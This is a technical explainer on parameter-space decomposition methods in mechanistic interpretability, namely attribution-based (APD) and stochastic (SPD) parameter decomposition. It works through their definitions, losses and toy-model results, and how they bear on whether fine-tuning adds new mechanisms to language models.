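# Parameter-space decomposition as a test for new mechanisms in neural networks

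## Weights, activations and the question of what training adds

Parameter decomposition methods split a trained neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, into a sum of simpler pieces. These pieces are candidates for the mechanisms behind the network's behaviour. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by studying their insides. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from which the later methods descend.

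These methods bear on a dispute about what further training adds to a language model. A model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then train it further, either on worked examples of the behaviour they want (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). Afterwards the model does things it did not do before. The further training may have built new mechanisms, strengthened existing ones, or connected existing ones in a new way. These changes can produce identical behaviour, so telling them apart requires examining the weights.

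### Weights, activations and rank-one matrices

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Its weights stay fixed after training, whatever the input. Its activations are the intermediate numbers that the layers compute for each input. A layer multiplies a vector of activations $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce $y = Wx$. Many layers then apply a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

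Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain two kinds of module. Attention modules carry information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position. Both add their results to a shared running vector, the residual stream. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a small transformer with four layers, a residual stream of 768 numbers and about 67 million weights. At each position, the model outputs a probability for each of 50,277 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words).

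A network's weights, written out in one long list, form a vector, and the space containing that vector is called parameter space. Training moves the vector step by step. Braun and colleagues argue that parameter space is therefore the natural place to look for the mechanisms that training builds.

A useful piece has to be much simpler than a whole matrix, and the simplest nonzero matrices have rank one. A rank-one matrix is the outer product of two vectors, $uv^\top$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $u_i v_j$. With $u = (3, 1)$ and $v = (1, 2)$,

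$$uv^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying an input by this matrix is equivalent to taking the dot product of $v$ with the input and scaling $u$ by the result. For the input $(2, 1)$, the dot product is 4 and the output is $(12, 4)$. For $(2, -1)$, the dot product is 0 and the output is $(0, 0)$. The output depends only on the input's component along $v$, and it is always a multiple of $u$. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) calls $v$ the read direction of a weight component and $u$ its write direction.

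Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices. The trouble is that any matrix of rank two or more is such a sum in endlessly many ways. Here are two for the matrix that leaves a two-number input unchanged:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

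Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way to split a weight matrix into rank-one pieces. It writes $W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, where the read directions $v_i$ are at right angles to each other, as are the write directions $u_i$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how much each piece stretches an input, and SVD orders the pieces from largest to smallest. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank of the matrix, so SVD never yields more pieces than the rank. It also does not take into account which inputs the network receives or what later layers do with the result.

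That ceiling is a problem because of superposition, in which a network represents or computes more things than it has dimensions or neurons by letting them overlap. Five directions spaced evenly around a plane each overlap their nearest neighbours by only 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees). If only one of the five is active at a time, a threshold in the next layer can remove the weak false signals on the others. A matrix that maps five inputs to these directions has five functions, but SVD splits it into at most two pieces. Small networks built for the purpose show superposition, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which superposition would explain, but this can also happen when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

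To find out whether a network needs some piece on a given input, researchers ablate it. They remove the piece, or shrink it by some fraction, and check whether the output changes. A language model's output is a list of probabilities, so the check needs a measure of how far apart two such lists are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

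If the intact network gives two candidate words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the ablated network gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2$, or about 0.37. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence serves as a distance, although swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes its value (here to 0.51).

### New machinery or old

Much of the argument about further training has been based on models' behaviour. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes two camps. One finds that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but hardly expands the set of problems it can solve given very many attempts, which looks like amplification. The other reports that long training runs, or tasks that require combining skills, bring out behaviour that the original model doesn't show even under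 extensive sampling.

Sampling cannot establish that a behaviour is absent, because one that never appears in a thousand tries may just be very rare. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether training adds a new ability or amplifies an existing one has no answer until one has measured what the base model could already do. Qu distinguishes two measurements, whether the model can already reach full solutions by chance and whether it can carry out each step in isolation. A model that can carry out every step but never chains them can gain a real ability from training without learning any new steps. The behavioural vocabulary is too vague to settle whether that ability counts as new.

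Both things can also happen in one run. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the early changes mostly concerned the format of the answers, and about 86% of the total strengthening of internal features happened within 50 steps. A further 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 0.300 to 0.408 under grading that ignored format.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) traces a fine-tuned model's gain in entity tracking (keeping straight which object is where in a story) to the strengthening of a mechanism the model already had. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) studies five mathematical tasks and finds new circuits after fine-tuning. A circuit is a set of network parts and connections that together produce a behaviour, and in these tasks changes to the connections mattered more than changes to the parts. Both papers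 may well be right about the tasks they studied. But whether a circuit that joins old parts by new connections counts as new depends on what one takes the parts to be, and the researchers chose the parts.

### Subtracting the old weights from the new

Subtracting a matrix's old weights from its new ones gives $\Delta W = W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}}$, which contains everything the training did to that matrix. Practically any training, useful or not, makes $\Delta W$ a nonzero vector in parameter space, so a nonzero difference doesn't show that training added a new mechanism.

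Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, give an exact version of this point for another purpose. They start from an idealised picture in which fine-tuning adds new circuits to an old model, and prove that any fine-tuned transformer equals, layer by layer, the old model's computation plus a "fine-tuning component". They define this component as whatever is left over, so the formula holds whether or not any new circuit formed.

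A three-by-three matrix with two working parts shows what the subtraction loses. One part reads the first input coordinate and writes to the first output coordinate, and the other does the same for the second. The third coordinate is unused in both the input and the output. We consider three possible updates to this matrix, each raising a single entry by 0.5.

- Row 1, column 1: the first part gets stronger.
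- Row 2, column 1: what the first part reads now also reaches the place where the second part writes. Two existing ends have a new connection.
- Row 3, column 3: the matrix now reads something neither part read and writes where neither part wrote.

Each of these differences has one nonzero entry, rank one, and a single nonzero singular value of 0.5, so no measure of size, rank or sparsity can tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires the list of parts in the old matrix, which the subtraction discards.

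Real updates are no easier to interpret. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned small language models on different kinds of data and compared the singular values of the updates. An update from instruction data had 97% of full rank, counting singular values above 1% of the largest, against 99.6% for pure noise. But its stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weaker ones, so the number of directions that training changed depends on the measure.

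The shape of the update also doesn't reflect what the model learned. Altaf trained one model on people's preferences between pairs of answers, then repeated the run with half the preferences swapped at random, so that there was no real preference to learn. The stable ranks of the two updates were 0.053 and 0.055 of the maximum. Training on text with its words scrambled gave the most concentrated update of all. In one released model family, the difference between two checkpoints that turned out to be unrelated had nearly the same stable rank as a genuine fine-tuning update (0.077 against 0.080). A comparison that kept the signs of the changes did separate real preferences from swapped ones, so the update contains information about training that its stable rank doesn't capture.

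A small share of changed weights doesn't prove that training only adjusted what was already there. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of weights effectively unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. But the updates they checked were over 99% of full rank, and much of the sparsity comes from number formats. With a stricter check for equality, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) puts the unchanged share at 36% to 92% for reinforcement learning. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) attributes part of even that to rounding, because the 16-bit format in which these models store weights rounds away very small changes, whereas at higher precision nearly every weight can change.

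The remaining option is to divide the difference into parts and interpret those. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies SVD to $\Delta W$ in a model that matches images with text. After the model was fine-tuned on pictures of flowers, the leading directions of the difference corresponded to phrases such as "alpine flowers", while the singular vectors of the full matrix barely changed. This is the most informative use of subtraction so far, but it does not show whether training added a new mechanism, because strengthening the model's old flower detectors would also produce a difference with flower-related directions.

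### What features leave open

Most work on the insides of language models has gone through activations. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activation vectors of the first. Given an activation vector $h$, it computes a long list of coefficients $z$, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds $h$ as a weighted sum of learned directions. These directions are its features, and together they form its dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

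$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt vector, the first term penalises errors and the second pushes coefficients towards zero. A transcoder has the same design and a different target: it takes the input of an MLP and predicts the output.

Cao and colleagues note that finding a feature does not directly show which weights create or use it. A feature that is present only after training may have appeared because the weights just before it changed, or because unchanged weights now receive different input from earlier in the network. Transcoders come closer to showing which weights are involved, since they model a computation, and Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder can be recast as a kind of parameter decomposition. But a transcoder's training only compares outputs, so its pieces need not add up to the network's own weights. Bushnaq and colleagues object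 that functions of a different form from the network's are hard to trace back to the parameters responsible.

The researcher chooses how many features the dictionary has, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this number is distinct from the unknown number of features in the model. Features split as dictionaries grow. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) recounts a well-known case in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, was replaced in a larger dictionary by separate features for its digits, letters and ASCII characters.

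The penalty on active features encourages this splitting. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) gives a toy case with two properties, A and B, that sometimes occur together. A dictionary with one feature for each property needs two active features when both occur. A dictionary with three features, "only A", "only B" and "both", always needs just one, so it scores as sparser even though it describes nothing more. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the dictionary size of their transcoders from about 4,000 to 32,000, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion, and a geometric check confirmed that the extra features were mostly splits. Splitting also makes it harder to link features to weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) shows that each fragment of a split feature gets only a fraction of the score that the whole feature would have had.

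A count of features before and after training therefore depends heavily on the autoencoder used to find them. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, which is enough to produce hundreds of "new" features in a model that has not changed. Using the same autoencoder for both models removes that source of error but leaves another, because the autoencoder can make a small change in activations look large. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that activations before and after fine-tuning kept a cosine similarity above 0.96, where 1 means the same direction, but that similarities were as low as 0.557 when the same activations were passed through a fixed autoencoder.

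Cao and colleagues call the missing method "parameter diffing". It would identify what changed in a model's mechanisms between the base version and the fine-tuned one, but they leave it to future work. The method would need a list of the mechanisms in the base model's weights to compare against, which in turn requires a definition of a mechanism in terms of weights.

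## Defining a mechanism as a component of the weights

Braun and colleagues base their definition of a mechanism on two premises. The first is that training builds mechanisms in parameter space, so each mechanism should be a vector in that space. The second is that the network doesn't need all of its mechanisms for any one input. Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may lie in many neurons and several layers, but together they make up one direction in parameter space. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output on inputs where the network uses the fact. Setting that part of the weights to zero should make no difference on any other input.

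Parameter components are vectors in parameter space that must meet three requirements. They must sum to the network's weights (parameter faithfulness), the network must need as few of them as possible on each input (minimality), and each must contain as little computational machinery as possible (simplicity). The whole weight vector could count as a single component without the simplicity requirement, and each individual weight could count as one without minimality.

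Why parameter space, though, and not neurons or activations? Braun and colleagues list four requirements for a space of mechanisms:

- It should cover the range from doing nothing to doing everything the network does. In parameter space, the zero vector and the full weight vector are the two ends.
- It should allow mechanisms that don't line up with single neurons, attention heads or layers.
- It should allow superposition, including more computations than there are neurons.
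- It should allow mechanisms that operate on several dimensions at once.

Parameter space meets all four requirements, but so do countless vectors in it that are unrelated to how the network works. The definition therefore depends on the three properties, and above all on what it means for a component to be unnecessary.

### Unused components

The obvious test is to run the network with only a few components switched on and see whether the output stays the same. Braun and colleagues show that this is too weak. Take a set of expert networks, each good at one of the target network's tasks and otherwise unrelated to it. Call their weight vectors $P_1, \dots, P_{C-1}$, and define one last component as whatever is missing:

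$$P_C = \theta^* - \sum_{c=1}^{C-1} P_c,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the target network's weight vector. The components now sum exactly to $\theta^*$, and a single expert is enough on any input. The decomposition passes, although it contains no information about the target's mechanisms.

Their stricter definition rules this out. Unused components must be removable in any combination, and by any fraction, without changing the output:

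$$f\Big(x \,\Big|\, \sum_c \gamma_c P_c\Big) \approx f(x \mid \theta^*),$$

where $\gamma_c = 1$ for the components in use and $\gamma_c$ can take any value between 0 and 1 for the rest. The expert networks fail, because removing half of them while leaving $P_C$ in place produces meaningless weights. Bushnaq and colleagues later named this property mechanistic faithfulness. Nobody can check it exhaustively. A hundred unused components can be switched on and off in about $10^{30}$ combinations, even before counting partial removal.

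### The shortest description

Braun and colleagues derive minimality and simplicity from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest one. Here the thing to describe is what the network does on an input, and the length is the number of bits needed to list the components it uses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}(x) = \sum_{c \text{ used on } x} \Big( \log_2 C + \alpha \sum_l \operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l}) \Big).$$

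$C$ is the number of components, and $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that lies in weight matrix $l$. Identifying one of the $C$ components takes $\log_2 C$ bits, and describing each of its rank-one pieces takes another $\alpha$ bits.

The formula also determines when two rank-one pieces belong to the same mechanism. With 128 components, naming one takes 7 bits. On an input that uses both pieces, listing them separately takes $14 + 2\alpha$ bits, while listing a merged component takes $7 + 2\alpha$. On an input that uses only one piece, merging adds $\alpha$ bits. Merging shortens the total description if it saves more bits on the first kind of input than it adds on the second.

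The size of a mechanism depends on $\alpha$, which the researcher chooses. At $\alpha = 0$, all components merge into the original weight vector. As $\alpha$ grows, components split, until in the limit each has rank one. The definition therefore determines a network's mechanisms only at a chosen resolution, and a comparison of two networks would have to hold that resolution constant.

### How APD works

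Gradient descent trains by adjusting numbers in many small steps, so it can't directly minimise a count of components or a rank, which both change in jumps. APD replaces them with quantities that vary smoothly. It trains a set of candidate components on three losses at once.

The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the target's weights and the sum of the components:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \Big\| \theta^* - \sum_c P_c \Big\|^2.$$

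For minimality, APD first estimates how much each component matters on the current input. Its estimate, the attribution, uses the gradient of each of the network's $d$ outputs with respect to the weights:

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d} \sum_{o=1}^{d} \big( \nabla_\theta f_o(x, \theta^*) \cdot P_c \big)^2 }.$$

In a single linear layer, the attribution estimate for a component $uv^\top$ is exact and equals $|v \cdot x| \, \|u\| / \sqrt{d}$. It is high when the input $x$ lies along the component's read direction $v$.

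Gradient-based attributions can be badly wrong in networks with nonlinear layers. Suppose three components contribute 3, −2 and −2 to the input of a ReLU neuron. The total is −1, so the neuron outputs zero, and small changes to the weights have no effect. All three components therefore get an attribution of zero through this neuron, even though removing either of the negative ones would raise its output to 1. Braun and colleagues expected the method to eventually need better attributions, and mentioned attention layers with saturated scores as another place where gradients are misleading.

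APD then keeps only the $k$ components with the largest attributions, adds them up, and runs the network again with these reduced weights, $\kappa(x)$. The minimality loss is the distance between the two outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = D\big( f(x \mid \theta^*),\, f(x \mid \kappa(x)) \big).$$

The selection runs over a batch of inputs, so $k$ is an average and need not be a whole number. Some experiments add a term that matches activations inside the network, because the reduced weights could otherwise produce the right output through a different computation.

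The simplicity loss penalises the singular values $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ of the components in use:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_{c \text{ in use}} \; \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p, \qquad p \le 1.$$

The penalty sums a component's singular values, each raised to the power $p$, as a stand-in for rank. With $p = 0.5$, the penalty is about 1.4 for a component with one singular value of 2, and 2 for a component with two singular values of 1, so it favors components with a few strong directions. To avoid computing an SVD at every step, APD stores each component as a sum of outer products and uses their norms in place of the singular values.

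### The toy networks

Braun and colleagues tried APD on three small trained networks for which they thought they knew the right answer.

The first is a standard toy model of superposition, which squeezes its input through a narrow layer and tries to rebuild it:

$$\hat{x} = \operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

One version of the network compresses 5 features into 2 dimensions, and another compresses 40 into 10. Each feature is active 5% of the time. When a single feature is active, the network needs only the matching column of $W$, because the ReLU removes the weak interference on the other outputs. The expected mechanisms are therefore the columns of $W$, each written as a rank-one matrix with zeros in every other column.

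APD found the columns, whereas SVD would be limited to 2 pieces in the small version and 10 in the large one. The average cosine similarity between a true column and its best match was 0.998 in the small version and 0.996 in the large one, but the recovered columns were only 0.893 and 0.935 of their proper length. Braun and colleagues suspect that each component had picked up small amounts of the others while fitting interference noise. Shrinkage of this size would complicate a comparison before and after training, because an error of 7% to 11% in a component's length could hide a modest strengthening or be mistaken for one.

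The second network tests computation. It receives 100 inputs, each active 1% of the time, and has to output $x_i + \operatorname{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each with only 50 neurons. A fixed random matrix embeds the inputs in a residual stream of 1,000 numbers, and its transpose reads the outputs back. The trained network achieved a lower loss than the naive solution, which would give 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignore the other 50. The trained network treated all 100 inputs alike, with several neurons contributing to each function. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation.

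APD started with 130 components, because some always died during training, and it learned a component for each of the 100 functions. To check these components, the researchers removed half of them at random. The loss rose only a little if the components for the active inputs were kept, but sharply if those were removed. Some components also contained part of a second function, so removing them hurt performance whenever that function's input was active.

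The third network spreads the same task over two layers of 25 neurons each. Starting from 200 components, APD again found components that matched single functions, now with weights in both layers. However, more components than before contained two functions.

Much of this mixing depends on $k$. On average one input is active at a time, but Braun and colleagues set $k$ to 1.28 so that a batch would almost never have more active inputs than components to handle them. Most batches therefore had more components than they needed, and APD split some functions across several. Setting $k = 1$ reduced the splitting, but more components then contained two complete functions. In the two-layer network, restricting every component to rank one in each layer mostly fixed both problems. Splitting a function would make a count of mechanisms too high, and merging two would make it too low.

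An appendix describes a fourth network whose correct decomposition is known because the researchers wrote its weights by hand. It computes four wavy functions, each with its own ten neurons across two layers. APD did worst on this network. Small changes in the settings led to very different results, and the researchers call the example they show cherry-picked. Even in that example, APD put some weights in the wrong component. The researchers suggest that APD may have struggled because the network was never trained, or because APD counts rank separately for each matrix and so penalizes a mechanism more when it is spread over two layers than when it is in one.

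APD also uses a lot of memory. Each component can be as large as the network, and the number of components could in principle approach the number of weights $N$, so in the worst case APD would store on the order of $N^2$ numbers. For the 67-million-weight transformer that Bushnaq and colleagues later decomposed, that would be about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$. Braun and colleagues considered APD suitable only for toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a successor that recovers those toy models more accurately.

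### Do the parts exist?

The definition assumes that networks contain separate mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, writing that a network without modularity could not be split into separable functional units. In a footnote, they add that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

Networks leave some weights idle on each input. For example, a ReLU neuron that outputs zero has no effect on later layers, and neither does a read direction orthogonal to the current activations. Modularity also requires the network to use the same groups of weights together repeatedly, whereas a network could in principle use a different mixture on every input. APD's training would still produce a set of components for such a network, so the existence of components is not evidence of modularity. The evidence has to come from how few components each input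 needs and whether the others can be removed in any combination.

A second assumption, which Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity, is that mechanisms sum to the network's weights. This can rule out having one component per feature. Suppose a matrix multiplies any two-number input by 5, in a network that represents three features along directions 120 degrees apart. Giving each direction $v$ its own component, $5vv^\top$, produces a sum that multiplies inputs by 7.5 instead of 5. Shrinking each component by a third corrects the sum, but each component alone then supplies only two-thirds of the output its feature requires. The matrix therefore has to count as one component.

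Braun and colleagues accept this result. They consider a linear map a single mechanism however many features pass through it, so they expect APD not to split features the way sparse autoencoders do. If the network learned to represent a fourth feature in the same plane, this matrix would not need to change, so training can add a feature without adding a component.

Nonlinear neurons make additivity harder to achieve. A ReLU neuron responds to the sum of its inputs, so removing one component's contribution can shift the point at which the neuron responds to another. The toy models provide little evidence on this, because in both the superposition model and the hand-written network every weight belongs to exactly one supposed mechanism, so the mechanisms must sum to the weights. Theoretical constructions for computing in superposition satisfy the additivity assumption, up to some noise. Whether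 large trained networks satisfy it is an empirical question, as Braun and colleagues say.

### The dispute over compressed computation

The compressed-computation network is the most interesting of the toy models because its neurons are shared, but it may not work as its designers thought. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the network's advantage over the naive solution to an incidental feature of its architecture.

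The network adds the output of its 50 neurons to a copy of the input that travels along the residual stream. If $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, that copy comes out as $W_E^\top W_E x$. The embedding vectors are random, so they overlap slightly (typically by about $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$), and the copy arrives a little scrambled. The neurons have to make up the difference. Their real task is

$$y = \operatorname{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^\top W_E,$$

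where $M$ mixes each input into the other outputs.

On the clean task, where $M = 0$, the naive solution ignores half of the functions. Ignoring one function gives a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} \operatorname{ReLU}(x)^2\,dx = \tfrac{1}{6}$, so the naive loss is 0.0833 per function. Networks that Bhagat and colleagues trained on the clean task did not beat this on sparse inputs. A network trained with mixing returned to the naive loss as soon as they continued training it without mixing. When they varied the size of a random mixing matrix $M$, the advantage over the naive loss grew until a typical entry was about 0.03, then shrank. The directions that the neurons read and wrote lay mostly among the top 50 directions of $M$.

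This is strong evidence that the mixing term produces the advantage, though the term doesn't fully explain the network. Weights that Bhagat and colleagues built from $M$ alone reproduced the general pattern but not the trained network's loss, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the curves come from single runs and have no error bars. Braun and colleagues had chosen the term "compressed computation" because they suspected that their network might differ from computation in superposition.

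The finding weakens APD's best result. The removal experiments still show that APD's components can largely be separated, but they can't show that APD recovered the network's true mechanisms. The expected answer of one mechanism per function was based on the designers' understanding of the task, and the network was solving a different task. Even under the designers' understanding, the expected answer was incomplete. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* leaves open whether the matrix that carries the neurons' output contains a hundred mechanisms or one.

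Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) present a repaired version in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection, which makes $M$ zero, and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. (Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so this is largely researchers correcting their own work.) One error of 0.4 and four errors of 0.2 give the same squared loss, but with the fourth power the single large error gives four times the loss of the four smaller ones combined. Under squared error the network still learned only half the functions. Under the fourth power it learned all 100 about equally well, as it did with every other exponent above 2 that they tried.

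Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then found that the network gives each function a codeword, a set of 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, with each neuron belonging to 10 to 12 codewords. When they moved one input's activations onto another input's codeword neurons, the strongest output switched to the second input in every pair they tested. Given the codewords, a description with three adjustable numbers came within 13% of the trained network's loss, while the naive solution's loss was 28 times the trained network's. The description is approximate, and the network's outputs are systematically too small. But because the description comes from the weights rather than the designers' expectations, it is a better standard for checking the results of APD and its successor than the original toy model had. They intend to use it for this, but their paper does not yet include the test.

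## When a component is in use: random and adversarial ablation

APD uses gradients to estimate which components matter on an input, then keeps a preset average number of them, $k$, which would not be known in advance for a real model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) drops both steps. It weakens parts of the network at random, checks whether the output changes, and uses the result to train a predictor of which parts the network does not need.

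SPD also uses smaller components than APD, splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents, $W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$. There may be more subcomponents than the rank of the matrix. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, storing one subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, whereas an APD component needs about 2.4 million for that matrix alone. However, SPD needs an extra step at the end, because a mechanism with several ranks or several layers has to be assembled from its subcomponents. The right grouping is obvious in the toy networks but not in a language model.

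### Causal importance

The causal importance of a subcomponent is a number $g$ between 0 and 1, saying how far the subcomponent must be kept on a given input for the output to stay the same. At $g = 1$ it can't be weakened at all, at $g = 0$ it can be removed entirely, and at $g = 0.95$ it can lose up to 5% of its strength. The subcomponent is multiplied by a mask $m$, which may lie anywhere between $g$ and 1:

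$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1.$$

The importances are correct if the output stays approximately the same for every choice of $r$, where $r$ can take a different value for each subcomponent.

A layer with three inputs and two ReLU neurons is enough to see which masks this allows:

$$y = \operatorname{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

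Let each column of $W$ be one subcomponent. On the input $(1, 1, 0)$ the neurons receive 2 and −1, so the output is $(2, 0)$.

- Column 1 supplies the 2. Weakening it lowers the output, so $g = 1$ and the only permitted mask is 1.
- Column 2 adds −2 to the second neuron, which has a bias of 1. The neuron stays off as long as $1 - 2m \le 0$, so $g = 0.5$ and the mask can be anything from 0.5 to 1.
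- Column 3 reads a coordinate that is zero on this input. It has $g = 0$, and any mask from 0 to 1 will do.

With $r = 0.3$ for all three, the masks are 1, 0.65 and 0.3. The second neuron receives −0.3 instead of −1, and the output is still $(2, 0)$. The importances change with the input. The input $(0, 0, 1)$ gives $(1, 2)$, and only column 3 matters.

APD's gradients would miss column 2 altogether, because the neuron it feeds is switched off.

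Causal importance differs from the effect of removing a single part. Suppose a network has two subcomponents and needs only one of them. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but they can't both have an importance of zero, because some permitted combination would then remove both. At least one has to count as important, and if they work equally well, the definition doesn't determine which. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* acknowledges the difference between causal importance and the effect of a single removal, since networks sometimes compensate for an ablation.

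### Learning the importances

There are infinitely many masks, so $g$ cannot be measured directly. SPD instead predicts it with a small neural network for each subcomponent, which has 16 hidden neurons in most of the toy experiments. The network's only input is the dot product of the subcomponent's read direction with the current activations.

At each training step SPD draws every $r$ uniformly at random, builds the masked matrices, runs the network with them and compares the output with the original. One draw per step turned out to be enough. The subcomponents and the predictors train together on four losses:

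$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{all matrices}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{one matrix}} + \beta_3 \sum_c g_c^{\,p}.$$

The faithfulness loss is the same as in APD. The two middle terms measure how far the output moves under random masks. One applies masks to all matrices together, and the other applies them to one matrix at a time, which is less noisy. The last term penalises importance. Without it, the predictors could minimise the two middle terms by outputting $g = 1$ everywhere.

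The middle terms raise a column's importance when masking it makes the output wrong, while the last term, a penalty, lowers it. If the predictor for column 2 above gave $g = 0$, then $r = 0.3$ would produce a mask of 0.3, the second neuron would receive 0.4, and the output would be wrong. The resulting gradient would increase $g$. No mask on column 3 makes the output wrong, so the penalty reduces its importance to zero.

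Penalising importance does not encourage the kind of splitting seen in sparse autoencoders. With a squared penalty, an autoencoder can replace one feature of strength 1 with two of strength 0.5 and halve its penalty, from 1 to $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. If SPD splits an essential subcomponent in half, the network needs both halves in full, so each gets an importance of 1 and the penalty doubles.

### Parts that cancel, and a lookup table

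The network must still work when any combination of unimportant parts is removed. Requiring this only when all of them are removed together would be much easier.

The easier rule fails when subcomponents cancel. Suppose that on some input one subcomponent adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so the easier rule classes both as unused, even though removing only one would change the output by 3. Bushnaq and colleagues consider both important on such an input because both affect the output, and the stricter rule classes them as important too. Random masks easily expose the problem. If both subcomponents have an importance of zero, their masks are drawn independently between 0 and 1, and the average squared error is 1.5.

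Bushnaq and colleagues give a more damaging counterexample, which extends the expert networks that Braun and colleagues used against the same weak rule. Each data point gets its own new component, which produces the right output on that point and has an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. A leftover component, with an importance of 0 on all data, again makes the components sum to the network's parameters. This decomposition passes the weak rule, but it is a lookup table of the training data. It can be built without looking inside the network, and it gives no help with a new input.

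For example, if a network has a single weight of 1 and each of 1,000 data points gets its own component of size 1, the leftover component must be −999 for the total to be 1. On any data point, keeping only that point's component gives the correct weight of 1. The stricter rule also permits keeping other components. Keeping the leftover as well gives a weight of −998, while keeping all 1,000 data-point components and dropping the leftover gives 1,000. Both make the output badly wrong, so the stricter rule rejects the table.

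The rule matters for any claim about a network as a whole. If $S_1$ is the set of components the network needs on input $x_1$, and $S_2$ the set it needs on $x_2$, then the stricter rule guarantees that

$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{c \in S_1} P_c\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{c \in S_1 \cup S_2} P_c\Big),$$

and likewise for $x_2$. Explanations of single inputs can therefore be pooled. A list of the mechanisms a network had before training is a pool of exactly this kind, gathered over many inputs, and under the weaker rule the entries on such a list could interfere with one another.

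### What SPD recovered

On the toy model of superposition, SPD found the columns of the weight matrix almost perfectly. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* also tests a version of the network with an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, inserted in the middle. This matrix can mislead methods that split features, because five features pass through a two-dimensional space but the matrix doesn't treat them separately. The correct decomposition has five subcomponents for the first matrix and two for the identity, which has rank two. SPD found these seven, but APD couldn't decompose this network correctly.

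| Network | Cosine similarity (SPD) | Length ratio (SPD) | Length ratio (APD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.893 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 1.000 | 1.010 | 0.935 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | 1.000 | 0.992 | not recovered |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | 1.000 | 1.031 | not recovered |

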